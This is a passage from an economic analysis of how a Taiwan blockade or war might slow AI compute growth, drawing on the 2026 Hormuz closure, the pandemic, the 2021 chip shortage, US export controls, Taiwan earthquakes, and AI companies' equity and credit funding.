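| Hormuz closure, 2026 | Forecast of world growth down from 3.3% to 3.1% | Four largest cloud companies raised their capex plans by over a tenth |
| Pandemic, 2020 | World GDP fell about 3% | World chip sales rose almost 7% |
| Chip shortage, 2021 | World GDP grew about 6%, but carmakers built millions fewer cars | Nvidia's data-centre sales rose 58% |
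| US export controls, since 2022 | China grew about 5% a year from 2023 | Chinese developers lost legal access to the best chips |
| Taiwan earthquakes, 1999 and 2024 | Taiwan's economy grew in both years | Chip plants stopped for hours in 2024 and for days or weeks in 1999 |

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran stopped most of the shipping through it. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to Business Today's *IMF flags prolonged economic fallout from Middle East war* (2026). The Gulf also normally supplied a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and about a third of its helium.

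The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been planning to raise its forecast of world growth in 2026 from 3.3% to 3.4%, as its chief economist said in an interview that RTÉ (2026) carried. Instead, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) cut the forecast to 3.1%. Over the same months, the companies that build AI infrastructure raised their plans:

| Forecast or plan for 2026 | January | April | July | October |
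|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth (IMF) | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Capex of four cloud companies | Over $640 billion | – | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |
| TSMC's capex | $52–56 billion | Near the top of that range | $60–64 billion | $60–64 billion |
| TSMC's revenue growth, in dollars | – | Above 30% | Slightly above 40% | About 44% |

The cloud companies are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Their totals come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which includes an estimate for Microsoft in January. With Oracle added, planned spending for the year reached as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Some of the increase paid for higher prices rather than more computing power. International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Meta blamed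 expensive components for one of its revisions.

The closure did less harm to world output than the loss of so much oil might suggest. The IMF estimated in October that the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had found other supplies, but actually cut it by about 0.3 points (Global Times, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). Gulf producers sent some oil through other ports, producers elsewhere pumped another 2 million barrels a day, and governments and companies released 4 million a day from storage. Consumption still had to fall by about 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter, about 25% of what the strait had carried.

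The IMF's April report also included an adverse scenario in which growth fell to 2.5%, and a severe one in which energy disruption lasted into 2027 and growth fell to about 2%. Its main forecast assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of 2026, but by October the IMF was assuming that the strait would not reopen until March 2027. Even so, its growth forecast was back at 3.1%.

AI spending was one reason the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1%. Its chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, described the forecast as the net result of the war and the AI boom in The National's *IMF cuts 2026 growth forecasts for Gulf economies* (2026). The IMF expected GDP to fall by 16.7% in Kuwait and 15.6% in Qatar, but raised its forecasts for suppliers of AI hardware such as South Korea and Malaysia. The world figure averaged a severe regional slump with an investment boom, so it was a poor measure of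 either.

### Epoch AI's forecast and the outcome

In April 2026, about six weeks into the war, Epoch AI predicted that even a long closure would probably not derail the growth of compute. Its main argument concerned profit margins. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price, that would have cost about $3 billion, which Epoch AI puts at under 3% of TSMC's revenue that year. (TSMC reported revenue of about $90 billion, so the share was slightly over 3%, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

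In Epoch AI's example of a $40,000 accelerator, $10,000 goes to suppliers. If power made up 3% of that, it would cost $300. Doubling the price of power would add another $300, less than 1% of what the buyer pays. TSMC keeps about half its revenue as operating profit, so power would have to become almost 18 times as expensive before TSMC lost money on the chip, even if Nvidia paid no more for it.

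Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70% when Epoch AI was writing. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies thought a year-long closure could push European prices to almost four times their pre-war level. Even that increase would be far too small to make chip production unprofitable.

Helium became physically scarce as well as more expensive. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers and keep out reactive gases, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that they use 24% of the world's supply. Losing a third of the supply still left almost three times what chipmakers needed, so they could keep working if they outbid other users and suppliers could deliver the gas.

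Epoch AI was more worried about data centres. Those in the United States were fairly safe, because American gas prices had hardly moved. US export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not buy more American gas. Existing data centres elsewhere would also keep running, since an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for over $15,000. But a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could stop some planned projects in Europe and Asia. In the Gulf, Iran had struck Amazon and Oracle data centres, and its Revolutionary Guard had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI.

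The forecast about chip plants has held up well. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), managers said the company bought helium and hydrogen from several regions and held safety stocks, and that Taiwan's government had secured enough LNG to last at least through May. TSMC expected no near-term disruption, though it warned that some chemicals and gases would probably cost more. Three months later, the prepared remarks in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) did not mention helium or LNG, and the company raised its capital budget.

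TSMC's revenue grew from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $40.2 billion in the second and $46.7 billion in the third. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that TSMC's quarterly profit set a record for the sixth time in a row. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.2% in the first quarter and 66.4% in the third. Any harm to TSMC from more expensive gases and chemicals was too small to show in these figures.

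The war may still have harmed AI despite these results. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips was still far above what TSMC could supply, and nobody knows how much the cloud companies would have spent in a peaceful year. Epoch AI's prediction about cancelled projects in Europe and Asia is also hard to check, because company totals do not show where the money went. The closure was also only partial by the autumn. The data firm Kpler put oil flows in mid-October at about 30% below their pre-war level, although attacks had cut traffic to a single tanker on one day.

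The Hormuz closure is a limited guide to a Taiwan war, mainly because high margins help a company outbid others for a scarce input, but not obtain one that cannot reach it. Taiwan generates 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas, which arrives by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG). In a blockade, TSMC could offer twenty times the normal price for LNG and still get none. Chips could also still be shipped during the Hormuz closure. The closure affected inputs that make up a small part of an accelerator's cost, and chipmakers could buy them elsewhere.

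### The 2020 pandemic

World GDP fell by about 3% in 2020, when the IMF had expected it to grow by a little over 3%. That shortfall of roughly six percentage points is slightly larger than the 5.3% loss Bloomberg estimates for a blockade of Taiwan. Chatham House likewise compares a blockade to the pandemic or the 2008–09 financial crisis. The comparison is reasonable for world output but would be badly misleading as a guide to the effects on AI.

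Chip sales rose by almost 7% in 2020, to about $440 billion. People bought laptops to work and study at home, and cloud companies bought servers to handle the extra traffic. TSMC's revenue grew by more than 30% in US dollars. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the financial year ending in January 2021, though part of the increase came from its purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker.

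AI research also continued. OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest language model, in May 2020, and in November DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier system. AlphaFold 2 is stronger evidence that research continued during the lockdowns, because its developers spent much of 2020 working from home, while OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-3 before the lockdowns began.

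Lockdowns in 2020 reduced output by closing restaurants, hotels, airlines and shops, which employ many people and serve customers in person. Chip plants were easier to keep open because they need few workers for the value of what they make, and those workers already wore masks and gowns. Taiwan also had very few infections that year, and its economy grew by about 3%. AI researchers could reach their computers over the internet.

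So a GDP loss as large as the one expected from a blockade does not by itself slow AI down. The pandemic doesn't show what happens when the loss comes from missing chips, because Taiwan's plants stayed open and planes kept carrying their products abroad. The pandemic may have helped AI by shifting spending from services to electronics.

### The 2021 chip shortage

A year later there was a real shortage of chips, but it mostly did not affect AI. Car production in Europe fell by an estimated 13%. The consulting firm AlixPartners forecast in September 2021 that carmakers worldwide would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue. That is about 0.2% of world GDP, although the two figures are not directly comparable because carmakers' revenue includes the value of parts and materials bought from other industries.

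Many of the missing parts were microcontrollers that cost a few dollars and came from old production lines. A modern car can contain more than a thousand chips, and some companies parked nearly finished vehicles in fields until the last chips arrived. These were the "golden screws" of Bloomberg's model, which assumes that a product can't be finished without them. That assumption was accurate for individual factories.

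Carmakers ran short of chips because they cancelled orders in the spring of 2020, expecting a long slump, and chip plants sold the capacity to makers of laptops, phones and games consoles. Demand for cars recovered within months, but by then the plants were full. Most carmakers bought chips through parts suppliers and had little direct contact with chipmakers. They also held small stocks to save money. A US Commerce Department survey found that chip users' median stock of key chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

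Carmakers were also minor customers. Automotive chips made up about 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2020, while smartphones made up almost half. Old production lines also earned too little to encourage anyone to build more.

Carmakers ran short of chips even though a company that would lose the sale of a $30,000 car for lack of a $2 part could afford to pay a hundred times the usual price. Some did pay brokers very high prices. But chip plants mostly allocate capacity months ahead, through contracts and long relationships, and a wafer started today takes months to finish. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies would immediately get all the chips they were willing to pay for in a Taiwan crisis.

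Carmakers put the scarce chips they had into their most profitable vehicles. General Motors favoured its large pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles, and reported record operating profits for 2021 despite selling fewer vehicles. The number of cars therefore fell by more than their total value. A rule that cuts output in proportion to chip supply would not account for this difference.

AI companies did well during the shortage. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 58% in the financial year that ended in January 2022. AI customers' advantage has grown since, and phones are now among the products under pressure. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing rose by 20% while its smartphone revenue fell by 11%, though phone sales are usually weak at that time of year. In the second quarter, high-performance computing revenue again rose by 20%, and smartphone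 revenue fell by 4%. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in both April and July that rising component prices were hurting consumer products.

Chip production reached a record in 2021 despite the shortage. Worldwide sales rose by 26% because demand had outgrown supply, with no loss of existing supply, and leading-edge plants ran at full capacity throughout. The episode helps in judging how car output would respond to missing chips, but how AI developers would respond to missing accelerators has not yet been tested.

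### US export controls on China

The closest thing to such a test is the US government's attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In October 2022, it banned sales there of the most powerful accelerators, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which the government also banned a year later. The rules have changed several times since, most recently to allow some sales of the H200.

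China's GDP shows no clear sign of the export controls. The economy grew by about 5% a year from 2023 to 2025. The IMF forecasts 4.5% growth for 2026, and The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that the fund attributes its latest small downgrade to oil prices and weak domestic demand. Even a complete halt to Nvidia's sales to China would be hard to detect in GDP figures, because those sales were about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or roughly 0.1% of Chinese GDP.

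The effect on compute is much easier to see. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. The export controls are not the only cause, because American companies would have spent more anyway. But Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Yet Chinese models stayed closer to the frontier than the difference in compute would suggest. If compute triples every year, a sevenfold gap is equivalent to ln 7 / ln 3 = 1.8 years of growth, or about 21 months. Epoch AI has separately estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the start of 2026. DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 H800s. (That covers the final training run and not the experiments before it.)

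Several things make it hard to know how much of this closeness would survive a stricter cutoff:

- Chinese companies stockpiled. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips before the rules tightened. DeepSeek's H800s were a type that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China for most of a year.
- Smugglers brought in more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000.
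- Chinese developers also rented machines in other countries, such as Malaysia, where the chips were legal. Counts of compute by location miss this.
- DeepSeek and others became more efficient. V3 activates only a small part of the model for each word it processes, and its engineers wrote unusually low-level code to work around the H800's slow connections between chips. Scarcity probably encouraged that work, though American developers were improving their methods at the same time.

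Chinese developers also read the leaders' published research, saw which products were possible, and could train their own models on the answers of American ones. A follower needs less compute to reproduce a result than the leader needed to discover it, because the follower can skip many failed experiments. After a Taiwan cutoff, American developers would have nobody ahead of them to copy, so the seven-month gap may understate how much losing chips would slow the frontier.

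The export controls also took effect in stages, and China could still buy or make other chips in the meantime. A blockade would give developers less warning and would stop the supply of legal, smuggled and rented chips from growing, since nearly all of them come from the same plants in Taiwan. The export controls show that a large loss for AI can have almost no visible effect on GDP, and that losing chips does not reduce capability proportionally, at least while better models exist elsewhere.

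### The Taiwan earthquakes

Past earthquakes have stopped Taiwan's chip plants, and they give some idea of how quickly intact plants can restart. On 21 September 1999, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.6 killed more than 2,400 people in central Taiwan. The country's main cluster of chip plants, in Hsinchu, was about 100 kilometres from the epicentre. The buildings held up well, but damage to the electricity grid left the plants without power for days. The shaking also broke quartz parts inside furnaces and ruined wafers in production.

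Most of the plants returned to near-normal output within a few weeks. Memory prices jumped in the meantime, and some computer makers ran short of parts. Taiwan's economy still grew by about 6% that year.

The earthquake of 3 April 2024, at magnitude 7.2 on Taiwan's own scale, was the strongest since 1999. Companies had built plants to withstand more shaking after the 1999 earthquake, and in 2024 the power stayed on. TSMC said that over 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. None of its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips, was damaged. TSMC put the cost at about NT$3 billion, less than half a per cent of its revenue that quarter, and quarterly revenue still rose by 10% in US dollars.

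A three-day stoppage has almost no effect on AI. Even if every plant had stopped completely, compute could hardly have fallen more than a few days behind, plus some extra time to replace ruined wafers. Customers could use chips that TSMC had already shipped. The difference between 1999 and 2024 suggests that recovery depends more on having electricity and undamaged machines than on the buildings.

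Both conditions would be harder to meet after a blockade or a war. In 1999 and 2024, ports and airports stayed usable, so suppliers could send replacement parts and engineers. A plant idle for months would need new supplies of gases and chemicals, and its engineers would have to recalibrate machines not meant to sit unused. If missiles had destroyed lithography machines, TSMC would have to order new ones from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and wait along with ASML's other customers. For plants undamaged by a blockade, restarting within weeks of ships reaching Taiwan again is therefore close to the best case.

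## How investors would respond

During a blockade, a fall in funding would probably make little difference to AI developers, because there would be few accelerators to buy. It could do more harm once Taiwan's plants restarted, when developers would need money for new chips and investors might be less willing to supply it. It could also do more harm in a milder crisis, if chips kept leaving Taiwan but frightened investors stopped paying for them.

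### Who pays for AI now

Most of the money for AI data centres has come from what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft earn in their other businesses, but those earnings no longer cover the cost. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) at $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, but the other three were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. That quarter, the four together spent about $27 billion more than they took in.

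They fill the gap mainly by selling bonds. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that these four companies and Oracle sold over $370 billion of bonds between January and 4 November 2026, about a fifth of all US bond sales by companies with good credit ratings. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to pay for 35% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, roughly the same share as in 2026.

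Smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, rent out accelerators but have no large older business to support them. They rely heavily on private credit, or loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market. KSL's *Private credit roundup* puts the debt of the well-known neocloud CoreWeave at about $50 billion. The investment firm Carlyle thinks the AI build-out could require roughly $1 trillion of private credit. Direct-lending funds, which make such loans, raised $129 billion for all purposes in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, they would take almost six years to raise $1 trillion.

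Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are a smaller source of AI funding. Epoch AI reports that the funds of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion. It estimates that Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, which it calls "significant, but not critical". The money matters more to individual developers. Humain, a Saudi company, provided $3 billion of a $20 billion round for Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. Two unnamed investors said MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, had joined OpenAI's latest round, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

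Developers that spend more than they earn also raise money by selling shares. Most recent figures for OpenAI come from unnamed sources. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, relaying CNBC, puts its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. By those figures, it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI had wanted to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. CNBC's sources say it raised $15 billion.

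Anthropic's figures are firmer because it published them when it listed on the stock market. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to founders who sold shares, and a separate sale to selected investors raised another $26 billion, so the company received close to $118 billion before fees.

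### The smaller of two limits

The amount of new AI capacity in any period is the number of chips that exist or the number that buyers can afford, whichever is smaller.

$$N=\min\left(S,\;\frac{F}{p}\right)$$

*N* is the number of accelerators companies install, *S* is the number available, *F* is the money buyers can raise, and *p* is the cost of buying and housing one accelerator.

Suppose AI companies planned to install 100 accelerators in a year and had just enough money to do so, but a blockade cut the supply to 10 and a crash halved their money. At the old price they could still afford 50, so they would install all 10, as they would have without the crash. Sellers would probably raise their prices until the companies could only just afford those 10. The crash would then reduce what Nvidia could charge, but not the number of accelerators in use.

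If chip supply returns to 100 but funding stays at half the plan, money becomes the limit. Companies would install 50, and the rest would sit in warehouses unless sellers cut their prices. Nvidia could do that because it earns a large margin on each $40,000 accelerator, but a price cut wouldn't reduce the cost of buildings, power and cooling. Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate for a complete rack works out at about $62,500 per chip installed. If Nvidia halved its price, the installed cost would fall by about a third, and the same money would pay for just over 70 accelerators.

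The table shows how a blockade would affect the world's stock of compute, assuming the stock would otherwise triple each year, the blockade removes 90% of the first year's deliveries, and chip supply returns to its originally planned level in the second year.

| Money available, as a share of the plan | Delay after one year | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|
| All of it in both years | 10.0 months | 2.4 months |
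| Half in the first year, all in the second | 10.0 months | 2.4 months |
| Half in both years | 10.0 months | 8.3 months |

A crash that ends with the blockade adds nothing to the delay, but one that lasts another year adds about six months if the plants recover. If the plants could supply only half of what they had planned for the second year, a shortage of money would again make no difference. A long crash would therefore add the most delay after a blockade that left the plants undamaged.

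Large cloud companies might have plenty of cash by then, because they could not spend it on servers that never arrived. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment. But it has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and it might have to pay for some of them during a blockade.

### A fall in share prices

A market crash would affect frontier AI fastest through developers that depend on selling shares. Investors who had lost a lot of money elsewhere might refuse to buy, or demand a much lower price. The developers would then have to cut research, raise their own prices or ask suppliers for more time to pay.

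The effect would depend on when each developer had last raised money. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI's operating loss would use up $15 billion in about four months, although it may have money left from the $122 billion it raised in March. Anthropic's loss was about a twentieth as large, so its $118 billion could last far longer. But Anthropic plans to spend much more on computing, and Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Goldman Sachs does not expect the company to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030.

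Developers would also need less money during a blockade. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, but it presumably would not pay full price for capacity that its suppliers failed to deliver. The greater danger would come when deliveries restarted and those payments came due.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft depend less on selling shares, but their managers could still cut spending to please shareholders. They did not do so in October 2026, when the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell by 13%. The company still expected its capital spending to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to more than $300 billion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

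### A credit squeeze

Brill, who manages bond investments at Invesco, suggests in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine the pace of AI. Lenders became much more cautious in the autumn of 2026, which affected the neoclouds first. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* counts at least 18 data-centre financings with yields above 10%. Some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15% to 16% in October. Insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost about $1.2 million a year, compared with a record $325,000 for Oracle.

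The CEO of Nebius, another neocloud, said some kinds of lending had temporarily become unavailable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened*. Nebius still borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi and said it was also using advance payments from customers.

High interest rates alone might not stop construction. Borrowing the entire price of the $4.5 million rack that Carpinelli and colleagues describe would cost $675,000 a year at 15% interest, about a tenth of the lowest annual rent they report. Those rents are list prices, and actual rents can be well below them. The owner also has to repay the loan before the chips become obsolete. But the gap between rent and interest helps explain why companies keep borrowing at rates that would deter most other borrowers. Their main problem is finding lenders who trust that the customers will keep paying.

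A Taiwan crisis would test that trust. Lawyers told Bloomberg's reporters that some customers can cancel contracts for computing capacity if a data centre is 180 days late. One hedge fund rejected a deal that set the limit at three months. A year without new accelerators would make nearly every unfinished data centre late enough for such customers to cancel. Owners could be left with large debts, empty buildings and no tenants just when lenders were trying to reduce their risks.

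The damage could then spread to frontier developers, which rent some of their computing power from these companies. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that if its suppliers lost access to financing, they might deliver capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all. Companies that rent GPUs to Microsoft have already fallen behind schedule, which is why Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned. Microsoft did not attribute the delays to financing, but a credit squeeze could cause similar delays on a larger scale.

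Microsoft or Google could pay for an unfinished project themselves if they wanted the capacity. A squeeze might therefore move data centres from small companies to large ones without much reducing the total number of data centres, at least while the large companies could borrow. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, warns that lenders already depend heavily on a few big companies to guarantee the neoclouds' debts.

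A war might hurt other borrowers more than AI companies. Vossos reports in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that companies used to sell fewer bonds when yields rose, but in 2026 yields and bond sales rose together because large technology companies kept borrowing. In one week of high yields, US companies sold $11.4 billion of bonds when dealers had expected at least $25 billion. If AI companies outbid others for scarce credit during a war, much of the resulting GDP loss would come from cancelled factories, shops and homes.

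### Higher rents for installed accelerators

Scarcity would also make every working accelerator more valuable. Suppose customers would have wanted three times as much compute after a year at the old rents, but a blockade held the stock to 1.2 times its starting level. Customers would want 2.5 times as much as existed. How far rents rose would depend on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. If *D* is demand at the old rents, *K* is the stock and ε is that elasticity, rents change by a factor of

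$$\left(\frac{D}{K}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

Rents would rise 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 1, about 1.6-fold with an elasticity of 2, and more than sixfold with an elasticity of 0.5. A crash would weaken the effect by reducing demand. If demand grew by only 50% instead of tripling, rents would rise by 25% with an elasticity of 1.

GPU rents rose sharply in 2026 even without a blockade. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that H100 rents had risen 40% as demand for models from Anthropic and others grew. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* relayed reports of a smaller increase in China.

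Estimates for the autumn also differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents have risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), on a Russian technology site, gives 143% and 54%. Both articles use data from Ornn Data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published, so they may be reporting different comparisons. Andreessen Horowitz also found that rents were 9% to 143% higher than normal depreciation would predict, which matches the range in the Russian article. The firm invests in AI, so it has a reason to publicise strong demand.

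Higher rents would shift compute from universities and start-ups to frontier developers that could afford it, but would not create any new compute. Owners would also keep running old chips that they might otherwise have retired. OpenAI rents most of its compute on long contracts, which would protect it from higher prices until those contracts ended. A developer looking for extra capacity would have to pay the new price at once.

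Higher rents would also offset part of the credit squeeze. A lender that holds accelerators as security faces less risk if their rental value has doubled. But CoreWeave and similar companies have already rented out much of their capacity on long contracts, so they would gain only from capacity they could rent out at new prices. Companies with finished data centres could find it easier to borrow, while those waiting for chips could find it almost impossible.

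### Markets could react before the first missing chip

CSIS's *Scared Strait* describes exercises in which people from hedge funds, pension funds, banks and multinational companies said how they would respond to crises over Taiwan, ranging from an accidental collision to a full invasion. Participants expected financial markets to react well before shortages or physical damage reached the rest of the economy.

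After a collision between a Chinese and a Taiwanese fighter jet, for example, hedge funds might sell large parts of their Chinese and Taiwanese holdings within hours. Some investors would sell even if they thought diplomacy would probably succeed, for fear of being the last to get out. CSIS found that the real economy would suffer comparable damage only in something like a blockade or combat, and that financial turmoil would substantially harm it only if the crisis dragged on.

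The exercises show what professionals expect to do, which may differ from what they would do with real money at stake. CSIS also published no estimates of how far prices would fall, and its account focuses on Chinese and Taiwanese assets. CSIS ran the exercises before Taiwan's election in January 2024, and American AI companies have since become much larger and much more dependent on Taiwan.

Even so, the results suggest that AI could lose compute in a crisis that hardly affects world output. Suppose China imposes a quarantine, chips keep leaving Taiwan, and nervous investors provide 30% less money than AI companies had planned for the year. If the world's compute would otherwise have tripled that year, it ends the year 2.4 months behind schedule, even though every chip was available. The closest of Bloomberg's scenarios, a rise in tension, lowers world GDP by only 0.2%.

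In a war or a full blockade, the market reaction could be larger than Bloomberg's model assumes. Bloomberg Economics warns of this, noting that the largest US technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500. TSMC's ten biggest customers were together worth $14 trillion when the report appeared in February 2026. A 20% fall in their shares would reduce their value by $2.8 trillion, about three times what the four cloud companies lost in October.

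Recent experience supports the warning. Bloomberg modeled the financial shock of a US–China war as similar to the market reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, after which the VIX peaked at about 36. The VIX closed above 50 in April 2025 because of tariffs. The high readings lasted only a few weeks, but it would be surprising if investors stayed calmer in a US–China war than in a trade dispute.

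### Share prices and spending in past shocks

AI companies have kept increasing their spending through several recent market shocks:

| Event | Market reaction | AI spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese drills, August 2022 | No severe reaction | No clear effect |
| US tariffs, April 2025 | S&P 500 fell 12% in four trading days | Large cloud companies kept raising it |
| Iran war, from February 2026 | Developers could still raise very large sums | Large cloud companies raised their plans |
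| AI sell-off, autumn 2026 | Nasdaq index fell more than 11% | Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend more in 2027 |

The August 2022 drills followed a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Bloomberg Economics' index of cross-strait tension peaked around that time. Markets reacted mildly, which CSIS attributes largely to the drills going as investors expected. TSMC cut its capital budget that October, but it cited weaker demand and late equipment deliveries. The drills are poor evidence of how investors would respond to a blockade, because investors correctly judged that the drills would soon end.

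In April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. Nvidia's shares fell by about 13% in four trading days, and the technology companies Klarna and StubHub postponed their stock-market listings. Trump suspended most of the tariffs within a week, and the S&P 500 was at a record high by the end of June. Meta raised its spending plan three weeks after the market's low point. In the third quarter, the four large cloud companies spent $113 billion, up from an average of about $63 billion a quarter in 2024. The tariffs interrupted fundraising for some companies, but too briefly to affect AI.

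The Iran war lasted longer and threatened Gulf investment in AI. Epoch AI thought in April that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz carried a high risk of disrupting this investment, because oil and gas exports supply much of the money that Gulf funds invest. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had said in March that they did not plan to change their investment strategies, and Emirati investors joined OpenAI's funding round in November. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May, and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June. OpenAI completed its $122 billion round in March but had apparently secured most of it before the fighting began.

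The war made borrowing more expensive. According to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*, inflation from the war and high energy prices helped push the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds above 5.3%, its highest since 2002. Heavy borrowing by AI companies also contributed, so the war's exact share of the increase is unknown.

Gulf money might be less reliable in a war over Taiwan. The Gulf states sell most of their oil to Asia, and Bloomberg estimates that such a war would push China, Japan and South Korea into deep recessions. Gulf exporters could lose customers even if their sea routes stayed open. The Gulf states could still sell other investments to keep funding AI, but they would probably get poor prices during a crash.

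The sell-off in autumn 2026 is the best test of the four, because investors were worried about AI itself. It affected companies very differently. OpenAI raised about half of what it first wanted, and several AI infrastructure companies struggled to list their shares. Yet Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its target range, when the Nasdaq was down more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A fall in share prices does not necessarily stop a developer with fast-growing revenue from raising money.

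In all four events, though, TSMC could still make and ship chips, so a developer could promise investors that their money would buy more compute within a year or so. During a blockade, a developer could not make that promise, and the high rental value of its existing machines might be the best thing it could offer.

### Would investors fund AI as a strategic asset?

Some investors might keep funding AI through a war because they saw it as too important to abandon. A government at war would want the best models, and a company that stopped building could fall permanently behind. This argument has some support from 2026, when large technology companies kept borrowing as interest rates rose. A strategist at TD Securities described the resulting supply of bonds as "price-insensitive", according to Vossos.

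But lenders can refuse even determined borrowers. A shareholder who believes in AI's importance can hope for a very large profit, whereas a bondholder receives at best the interest and principal. Some banks and insurers are close to the limits they set on lending to data centres. They set those limits to protect themselves in case their judgement is wrong, so greater enthusiasm for AI would not remove the limits.

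Several of the investors with the strongest strategic reasons to fund AI would be among the first to suffer in a blockade. Nvidia and AMD bought shares in Anthropic's private sale alongside Alphabet and Microsoft, and Broadcom has been arranging $60 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic and others will use. All three chip designers depend on TSMC, so they would lose most of their new AI sales if Taiwan's exports stopped. Alphabet and Microsoft would fare better because they could keep earning money from their installed machines. Google owns around 13% of Anthropic and Amazon almost 15%, so both have another reason to keep it in business.

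The objection is therefore more convincing for a few leading developers than for the whole industry. Cloud companies with cash and working data centres could probably support Anthropic or OpenAI through a year of blockade, but paying for a full recovery would be much harder. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest cloud companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, and they could not keep spending that much for long without borrowing, however important they thought AI was.

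## How governments would redirect chips and money

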